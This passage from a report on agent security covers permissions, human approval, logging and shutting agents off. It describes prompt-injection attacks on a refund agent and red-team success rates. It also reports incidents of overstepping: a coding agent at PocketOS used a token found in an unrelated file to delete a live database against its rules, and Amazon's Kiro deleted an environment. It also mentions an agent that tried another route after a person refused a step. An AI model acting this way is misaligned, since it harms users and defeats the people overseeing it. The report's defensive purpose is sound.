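5. The server checks that the token is valid and that the login service issued it for this server.

The last check matters because an agent may use dozens of servers, some of them run by strangers. Without it, a dishonest parcel-tracking server could try using the token it received from the refund agent on the payment system. MCP also forbids servers from passing such tokens on. But tokens name their intended server only if the login service supports this, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) security rules.

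If the agent has permission to read orders and then tries to issue a refund, the server can refuse and list the missing permission. The agent's software should then request a token that covers the new permission and all the earlier ones. This lets an agent start with very little access, but its access grows over a long task and the process never reduces it. Issuing a new token for each support case would reset the agent's access.

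All of these rules are optional, and they do not apply to an MCP server that runs as a local program on the agent's own computer. Such a server takes its credentials from the computer's settings. A company that buys a tool "with MCP support" therefore has to ask whether the tool checks tokens. Under the core rules, tokens work for whoever holds them, so a company that wants DPoP has to add it.

### What changed in July 2026

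The current version of the Model Context Protocol came out on 28 July 2026 and had not been replaced by September, according to WorkOS (2026). The announcement describes it as the largest revision since the protocol's launch (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, a server opened a session with each agent, and later requests had to include the session's number. Now each request is self-contained, so any copy of the server can answer it.

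A server that needs to keep data between requests, such as the details of a half-finished return, can give the model an identifier to send back with its next request. The announcement presents the model's ability to see and reuse the identifier as an advantage, but a confused or manipulated model could send back the wrong one. The payment server should therefore check that each return belongs to the case named in the token.

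Requests must also include the tool's name in a header. A gateway in front of the company's servers can therefore block `issue_refund` for every agent except the refund agent without reading the whole request. The server rejects a request whose header and contents don't match, so an agent can't get past the gateway by labelling a refund as a search.

Six of the changes concern authorisation. The most important one for security addresses a mix-up attack, in which a malicious login service tricks the agent's software into sending it a one-time code issued by a legitimate service. When a response names the service that issued the code, the software must now check that it is the service it originally contacted. Login services do not yet have to include their names, although a later version should require it. The other changes mostly cover registration, token renewal and how agents find login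 services.

SpruceID complains that MCP permissions are often too vague and that asking a person to approve every new connection creates needless work. In *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, Carleton (2026) announced an MCP extension in June that addresses the second complaint. The company's IT or security team decides centrally which servers employees' agents may use, and employees log in once (Model Context Protocol, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta are adopting the extension. Central control spares employees repeated approval requests, but one careless rule will affect everyone.

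### The refund agent's policy

MCP can carry a permission called "issue refunds", but the company has to decide what that permission covers. Here is a full policy, with invented amounts:

```
Agent:      refund-agent
Owner:      head of customer support
Valid for:  one open support case, named in the token

ALLOW reading an order
   if it belongs to the customer in the case

ALLOW adding notes to the case and replying to its customer

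ALLOW a refund if all of these are true:
   1. The order belongs to the customer in the case.
   2. The money goes back to the card that paid.
   3. The customer paid within the last 60 days.
   4. Total refunds on the order stay within its price.
   5. The agent's refunds to this customer stay within
      $50 over 30 days.
   6. Refunds by all copies of the agent stay within
      $2,000 today.

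ESCALATE a refund to support staff
   if it meets conditions 1 to 4 but fails 5 or 6

REFUSE everything else
```

Three requests about broken lamps would have different results:

| Request | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $38 to the card that paid, with no earlier refunds | Permit | It meets all six conditions |
| Refund $80 to the card that paid, with no earlier refunds | Escalate | It exceeds the customer's $50 limit |
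| Refund $38 to a different card | Refuse | It fails condition 2 |

The fifth condition closes the gap that a limit of $50 per refund would leave on its own. As with the single pair of shoes, the payment system has to reserve the money before paying it, in case two copies of the agent act at once.

The last line makes the policy deny any action it does not list, so nobody at the company has to think of forbidding the agent to change a customer's email address.

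### Why least privilege is hard for agents

This policy suits refunds because most refunds are similar. But if a customer writes that a lamp and its replacement both arrived broken, a good support agent might check the courier's records, look for complaints about the same batch, and offer a discount on a sturdier model. The policy allows none of these actions. The company could add them, but the next unusual case would need different ones.

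Least privilege requires a company to know what access a task needs, but with an agent the company may not know until the task is under way. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to apply the principle when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". SpruceID acknowledged the difficulty in its reply.

Broad access would cover the unusual cases, but NIST's specialists warn that it may lead an agent to use tools or data nobody expected, and that the agent might delete a whole dataset in pursuit of its goal. Narrow access has limits too, because an agent that meets an obstacle may exploit a weakness in another system or use a forgotten password it finds. A company that restricts the refund agent's own account should therefore also remove old passwords from the files the agent can read.

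Combined data can be as risky as combined actions. A manager might be allowed to see the staff rota and the team's weekly sick pay, but not who was ill. An agent that reads both could work out who was ill and include that in an answer. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of combined data and decide whether a user may see it.

SpruceID proposes writing permissions in a language such as Cedar, which software can analyse mathematically. The lamp company could then check whether any combination of its rules lets the agent refund more than $50 without staff involvement. This check would catch a badly written rule, but it can't show whether $50 is the right limit or whether the agent has enough access to do its job.

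Setting limits according to what could go wrong seems more practical than predicting every step. Reading the courier's record for an open case does little harm, so the company can allow it without knowing when the agent will need the record. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders should have narrow rules. The owner can start with a strict policy, review the refused requests each week and allow the reasonable ones.

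### Making the decision outside the model

The payment system should enforce this policy itself, as with the original $50 limit. Before every refund, it can query a policy engine, a program that applies the company's rules to the facts of the request and returns a decision.

AuthZEN, a specification from the OpenID Foundation, standardises the question and the answer, so that a company can change its policy engine without rewriting every system that uses it. For the $80 refund, the payment system might send this:

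```
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "refund-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "issue_refund" },
  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "84107" },
  "context": {
    "case": "5521",
    "order_belongs_to_case_customer": true,
    "to_original_card": true,
    "days_since_payment": 12,
    "order_price_usd": 80,
    "earlier_refunds_on_order_usd": 0,
    "amount_usd": 80,
    "customer_refunds_30_days_usd": 0,
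    "agent_refunds_today_usd": 410
  }
}
```

The answer would be:

```
{ "decision": false, "context": { "reason": "staff_approval_needed" } }
```

An AuthZEN decision is either true or false, with no value for "ask a person". To require a person's approval, the company has to put that request in the accompanying reason and program the payment system to act on it. The payment system must also take the facts for the decision from its own records. If the agent filled in `to_original_card`, someone who had manipulated the agent could change the decision.

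Next Generation Access Control (NGAC) represents the rules themselves as a graph, a network of links between users, objects and their attributes. For example, the refund agent might be able to act on order 84107 only while both are linked to case 5521. When the case closes, the system removes the agent's link, which ends the agent's access to every order in the case. Booth and colleagues consider NGAC suitable for agents partly because it can update permissions in response to such events. Limits on running totals, such as $50 over 30 days, fit less naturally into a graph, so the payment system might check those itself. The two standards can be used together, with AuthZEN carrying the question of whether an agent may act to an engine that uses NGAC.

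### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

A customer's message to the refund agent describes a broken lamp, then says in tiny pale letters that company policy has changed and refunds should now go to a different card. The model receives both the company's instructions and the customer's message as text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences carry authority. It may therefore request a refund to the new card, but the payment system will refuse the request under condition 2.

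This problem is a case of the confused deputy, in which someone tricks a trusted program into misusing its authority. Norm Hardy named it in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler, a program that translates code, that had permission to write to a company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to save its output. One user, who had no permission to change the billing file, gave its name, and the compiler overwrote the company's bills.

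The refund agent is in the compiler's position. The customer can't issue refunds, but can write to an agent that can.

Ordinary software in an agent's tools can become a confused deputy as well. The Model Context Protocol's (MCP) *Security Best Practices* lists this attack first and gives the example of an MCP server that acts as a proxy, passing agents' requests to another company's service. The proxy may use one identity at that service for all the agents. After a user has approved the proxy once, the service may skip the approval page. An attacker can then connect their own software to the proxy, send the user a link and receive access that the user never agreed to give. The proxy can prevent this by asking the user to approve each agent program separately.

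### How often attacks succeed

Published success rates for attacks on AI agents vary widely because researchers count different things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 AI agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 of them, about 3%, got an agent to break its rules. That is the rate per attempt, and an attacker can keep trying. When the researchers ran a selection of the strongest attacks against 19 models, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules in the test within 10 to 100 attempts.

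In August 2025, Anthropic tested its browser agent on 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's defences and 11.2% of the time with them. That November, with a newer model and better defences, it reported an attack success rate of about 1% against an automated attacker that combined known techniques. The tests differed, so the fall from 11.2% to about 1% is not an exact measure of progress.

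These results all come from models more than a year old, and none involved an agent like the lamp company's. Current models may resist attacks better. But a refund agent reads messages from thousands of strangers, any of whom can try again if an attack fails, so the company should assume that some attacks will succeed.

### What permissions can and cannot prevent

Suppose an attacker persuades the agent that an undamaged $45 lamp arrived broken. The refund is under $50 and goes to the card used for the purchase, so it meets all six conditions, and the company loses $45 while the attacker keeps the lamp.

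If the attacker repeated this through 100 accounts in one day, the company would lose $4,500 without a daily limit. With the $2,000 limit, the agent would pay 44 of these refunds, or $1,980, and the rest would go to staff. Honest customers who ask for a refund later that day would also have to wait for staff.

The agent can make the same mistake without an attacker. A customer might complain about a torn box, and the agent might take this to mean the lamp is broken and refund $38. The policy engine checks the amount, the card and the dates, but it cannot check whether the lamp works.

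Permissions are better at protecting other customers. An attacker might inject an instruction to list everyone who bought a lamp that week and include their addresses in the reply. But the agent's token covers only the current customer's orders, so the agent has no other addresses to send.

SpruceID compares prompt injection to holding a photograph up to a face scanner. Designers of face scanners expect some fakes to get through and add other protections to limit the consequences. SpruceID sells the kind of credentials it recommends, but the comparison is good.

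### Removing the agent when its work ends

When case 5521 closes, the login service stops issuing tokens for it, and the last one expires within ten minutes. The refund agent keeps its identity for other cases but loses access to this customer's orders.

To retire the agent completely, the company should use SCIM to disable its accounts in the support and payment systems, then delete its SPIFFE registration so that no copy can obtain a new certificate. Certificates and tokens it already holds may work until they expire, unless each system also checks whether the account is still active. SCIM works only with systems that support it. If a developer gave the agent a permanent key to a courier's service, someone has to cancel that key by hand, and will remember to only if the key is on the company's list.

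The company should look for forgotten agent accounts, since another agent or a thief could use them. It should also avoid giving a retired agent's name to a new one. Otherwise, someone investigating a refund from last year may blame the wrong agent.

### Guidance from NIST and the OpenID Foundation

Companies can already buy or download software for most of these steps, but NIST has not yet published a tested design that combines them for agents. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues proposed building one at the NCCoE with commercial products. They asked for comments on possible uses, identification, authentication, authorisation, record-keeping and prompt injection. They listed MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE, SCIM and NGAC as candidate standards.

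The paper covers only agents inside an enterprise and suggests three uses for them: helping staff with everyday tasks, analysing security information, and developing software. None of these is much like a refund agent, which the company controls but the public sends requests to. A design based on those uses might do too little to guard against hostile messages from customers.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a conference talk on 10 November. The notice still described the demonstration project as planned, and the NCCoE project page gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". In late October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a series on agent identity.

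The OpenID Foundation started earlier, publishing South's white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, on 7 October 2025. The paper separates the tools that companies can use for today's agents from longer-term problems, such as controlling access for very large numbers of highly autonomous agents. In a later submission to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) says that agents need more detailed answers from identity systems than most organisations' installed systems can provide. For example, if the lamp company's payment system could only turn refunds on or off, the company would have to build the $50 limit itself.

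## Human approval, logs and shutting an agent off

Under the lamp company's policy, a member of staff must approve an $80 refund. This protects the company only if that person reads the request, and people who receive too many requests tend to stop reading them.

### Which actions should wait for a person

An action should usually wait for human approval if it is large, hard to undo or new. Size includes the number of people affected as well as the amount of money. New actions are worth reviewing because the company has no record of how the agent handles them.

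*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that when an agent asks software professionals for permission, they consider what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. The study recommends against treating all actions of one type as equally risky. For example, deleting a file that has a backup is much safer than deleting the only copy.

The lamp company could sort its agents' actions like this:

| Action | Size | Can the company undo it? | New for this agent? | Wait for a person? |
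|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a note to a support case | Small | Yes | No | No |
| Refund $38 to the card that paid | Small | Not reliably | No | No |
| Refund $80 to the card that paid | Larger | Not reliably | No | Yes |
| Order lamps from an unfamiliar supplier | Medium | Perhaps, before delivery | Yes | Yes |
| Email 5,000 customers about a recall | Large | No | Yes | Yes |

Some small, reversible actions should wait for human approval too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer for the coding agent Claude Code. The reviewer's rules block attempts to turn off logging or change the agent's own permissions. Either change takes seconds to reverse, but turning off logging could hide a much more harmful action, and changing permissions could allow one.

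### What approval costs

In a hypothetical company, agents take 400 actions a day and a person needs 15 seconds to judge each one. Judging them all takes 100 minutes a day. If the company requires approval for only the riskiest 3%, the person judges 12 actions in 3 minutes.

Fifteen seconds is realistic for a quick decision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers approve or deny agents' requests. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33.2 seconds with a fuller one that explained the consequences. A company that asks for approval less often has more time to use the fuller prompt. At 33.2 seconds each, 400 approvals would take 3 hours and 41 minutes, but 12 would take less than 7 minutes.

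The saving depends on choosing the right 3% of actions for human review. Nobody reviews the other 388 before they happen, so fixed limits, such as $50 per customer over 30 days, have to contain any mistakes.

### Approval fatigue

NIST's identity specialists compare agents' constant permission requests to an attack in which a thief with a stolen password keeps triggering login prompts on the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for permission can teach its user the same habit, even with no attacker. The approvals then lose their value as evidence, because the user is on record as accepting responsibility for actions they never considered.

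Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of those requests were probably safe, so the rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

To test whether people catch bad requests, Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was using the results to justify a new product setting. Still, the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue.

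People did better in two smaller studies in which bad requests were common. Half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were unsafe, and volunteers with the ordinary prompt refused 45% of those. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the user's request, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time. Some approvals may have been deliberate, since 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight.

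Bad requests are rare in most workplaces, so Anthropic's test, with one in each session, is probably closer to what a company's staff face.

Fatigue can also lead people to turn approval off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

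### Writing a request that people can judge

Even a careful person can't judge a request that omits the important fact. In Hossain and colleagues' main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A prompt injection makes the agent copy the raw invoices into report.csv, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks normal, so nothing in the approval request gives a reason to refuse.

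The improved prompt quotes the user's original instruction, shows the exact file and recipient, and states that the file contains data from the raw invoices. Volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests with this prompt and 55.0% with the ordinary one. Their approval of legitimate requests also fell slightly, from 91.7% to 85.8%.

Most of the improvement came simply from having the facts. A plain chronological list of the same facts cut unsafe approvals to 32.5%. The study was too small to establish that the improved prompt was better than the list.

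SpruceID recommends that a request for extra permission make sense to someone who hasn't followed the task. For the $80 refund, staff might see: "Refund $80 to the card that paid for order 84107, 12 days ago. The customer reports a broken lamp and sent no photo. No earlier refunds." The payment system should supply the amount, card and history from its own records, as it does for the policy engine. It should also tie the approval to this exact refund, so that approving $80 doesn't permit a refund of $90.

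### Alternatives to approving each action

A person can approve a plan before the agent starts. NIST's specialists mention approved "flight plans" as a way to reduce fatigue. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This suggests they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

A person who approves an agent's plan can't know what the agent will read while carrying it out. The plan "Check the order, confirm the damage, issue the refund" looks the same whether the customer's message is honest or contains a prompt injection. The company should require a new approval whenever the agent departs from the plan or exceeds an amount in it. Refusing one step may not be enough to enforce a limit. A person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, but the agent then tried another approach,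 and the person couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had in mind.

Users can also write standing rules. A second group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far. A person had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. Standing rules help most when they decide in advance whether an action is allowed, as the lamp company's "refuse everything else" does.

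A separate AI model can review actions instead. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. It also blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be one or two a day at the company with 400 actions a day.

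The reviewer doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to approve an action. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It seems right to use fixed limits for all actions, an automated reviewer for routine ones, and a person for the 12 riskiest.

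Checking the finished work is a weaker substitute. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made errors with no visible symptoms. They were often highly confident even when they missed those errors, partly because they ran only generic checks.

### What to log

When a refund goes wrong, the company needs to find out who allowed it and what the agent had read. An entry for the $80 refund could look like this:

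```
Time:        2026-12-03 14:20:07 UTC
User:        the lamp company
Agent:       refund-agent, configuration 41
Permission:  token no. 7715, for case 5521, under policy 12
             approved by staff member 208 at 14:19:52
Action:      refund $80.00 on order 84107 to the card that paid
Inputs:      customer message 3 (from outside the company)
             order record 84107
Result:      paid, reference R-55102
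Previous:    9f3a...c1
```

The configuration number identifies the AI model and instructions in use that day. The inputs would let an investigator find other refunds that followed similar messages. Booth and colleagues likewise want to connect agents' actions to a human authorisation and track the prompts and data behind them. The entry gives only the token's number, because someone could steal a token stored in the log.

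The payment system should write the log entry, because an agent's own report of its actions may be wrong. It should also log refused requests, which may be the first sign of an attack. If it can't determine where information came from, it should record the source as unknown.

### What tamper-evident logging proves

The last line of the entry makes the log tamper-evident by storing a hash, a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone later changes the earlier refund from $80 to $30, that entry's hash will no longer match the one stored in the next entry.

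A person who controls the whole log could change an entry and recompute every code after it. The company can guard against this by sending the latest code to an outside auditor every evening. If anyone later changes or deletes that day's entries, the auditor can detect it.

This proves only that the entries have not changed since the auditor received the code, not that they were accurate when the system wrote them or that every action has an entry. If a developer's forgotten key lets an agent bypass the payment system, the log will omit what the agent did that way, even though no one has altered the entries. A recorded approval also doesn't show that the person read the request.

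Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log both their actions and their intent in a way that others can verify. Actions are easier to log this way than intent. A log can record the reason an agent gave for a refund, but the model generates that reason as text, and it may not be what led to the refund.

### Shutting an agent off at noon

Suppose the company decides at noon to shut off its refund agent and the purchasing agent that orders lamps from a supplier. Both have just received new tokens, and the supplier has just fetched the purchasing agent's public key. How long each can continue depends on which control the company uses:

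| What the company does at 12:00 | What it stops | When it takes full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks the refund agent in the payment system | Refunds by every copy of the agent | 12:00 |
| Stops an agent's program | New steps by that copy | 12:00 |
| Stops issuing five-minute tokens | Requests to services that accept them | 12:05 |
| Stops issuing one-hour tokens, which the service does not recheck | Requests to that service | 13:00 |
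| Removes the public key, which the supplier stores for 24 hours | Orders signed with the matching private key | 12:00 the next day |

A service could close the one-hour gap by checking the token with the login service at every request. The refund agent's usual ten-minute token would expire at 12:10.

Stopping the program on one server leaves copies of the agent running on others, and a thief who has copied a token or private key can still use it. The payment system's block stops refunds in all these cases, but the agent could still send customers messages. The company should therefore block the most harmful actions first, then stop every copy of the program, and then cancel the tokens and keys.

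Signing keys are the slowest to cancel because Web Bot Auth gives the company no way to notify sites that have stored one. The company can telephone the supplier and ask it to block the agent's address. It should also keep its key directory online because, according to Meunier and Major, sites must stop accepting a key that is missing from the directory but must not discard their stored copy if they can't reach the directory. Taking the whole server down could therefore keep a stolen key working for longer. The supplier may also have opened a session after checking an earlier signature, and that session can outlast the key unless the supplier ends it.

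Some work may continue after all this, so the company has to check for refunds already on their way to the bank, scheduled emails, and tasks the agent has passed to other agents.

### Damage by agents with valid access

A shut-off control can't prevent damage that takes only nine seconds. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Crane, describes how this happened in April 2026 at Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credentials problem while working in a test environment. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

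The agent searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Someone had created the token to manage web domains, but it was valid for the whole account. One request deleted the live database and made its backups unavailable. The next day, people arrived to collect rental cars and the firms had no record of their bookings. The project's written rules barred the agent from taking destructive steps unless a user asked for them.

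A token limited to domains could not have deleted the database, and a delay would have let PocketOS cancel the deletion whichever token the agent used. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours but its API carried them out immediately. Railway recovered the data and added the same delay to the API. Abdelwahab also says narrower tokens existed but the setup process did not make the choice clear, whereas Crane says tokens of this type could not be restricted.

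Crane published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model asked to explain a disaster will usually produce a plausible explanation. Railway's record of the request is much better evidence of what the agent did.

In December 2025, an Amazon cloud service that helps customers track their costs failed. Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said any tool or person could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions.

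Both accounts can be true, since the role allowed the change and the agent chose to make it. The missing controls were a narrower role and a second person's approval. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that such approval was not required at the time. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

### Acceptance tests for the refund agent

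An auditor can check most of these controls in a day, using a copy of the payment system with test cards. The pass conditions follow the lamp company's policy, except for the staff test, whose threshold is invented:

| Test | Pass condition |
|---|---|
| Request a $38 refund that meets all six conditions | The system pays it without asking staff |
| Request an $80 refund | No money moves until a member of staff approves |
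| Get approval for $80, then request $90 under the same approval | The system refuses to pay |
| Request two $30 refunds for one customer at the same moment | The system pays one and sends the other to staff |
| Bring the day's refunds to $1,980, then request $45 for a new customer | The request goes to staff |
| Request a refund to a different card | The system refuses, whatever the agent's reason |
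| Use the token for case 5521 on another customer's order | The system refuses |
| Search every file and setting the agent can read for credentials | The auditor finds only the agent's own short-lived ones |
| Disable the agent at noon during a case | Refunds stop at 12:00, and no system accepts its token after 12:10 |
| Choose 20 refunds from the bank's records | Each has a complete log entry |
| Change one old entry in a copy of the log | The hash check finds the change |
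| Mix 20 improper requests into a month of normal ones for staff | Staff refuse at least 18 |

The auditor should try to trick the agent into making the forbidden requests, and should also send those requests straight to the payment system with the agent's token. If the auditor only tries tricks and the agent refuses, the auditor won't learn whether the payment system would have stopped the refund.

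Starting from the bank's records also matters, because an auditor who starts from the log can check only the refunds that someone logged.

The staff test will probably be the hardest to pass. If staff refused improper requests at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would refuse about 3 of the 20. A company that fails should first try sending staff fewer requests with better information, then repeat the test.

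It should also rerun the full set whenever it changes the agent's model, instructions or tools, even if the agent keeps its name and permissions.
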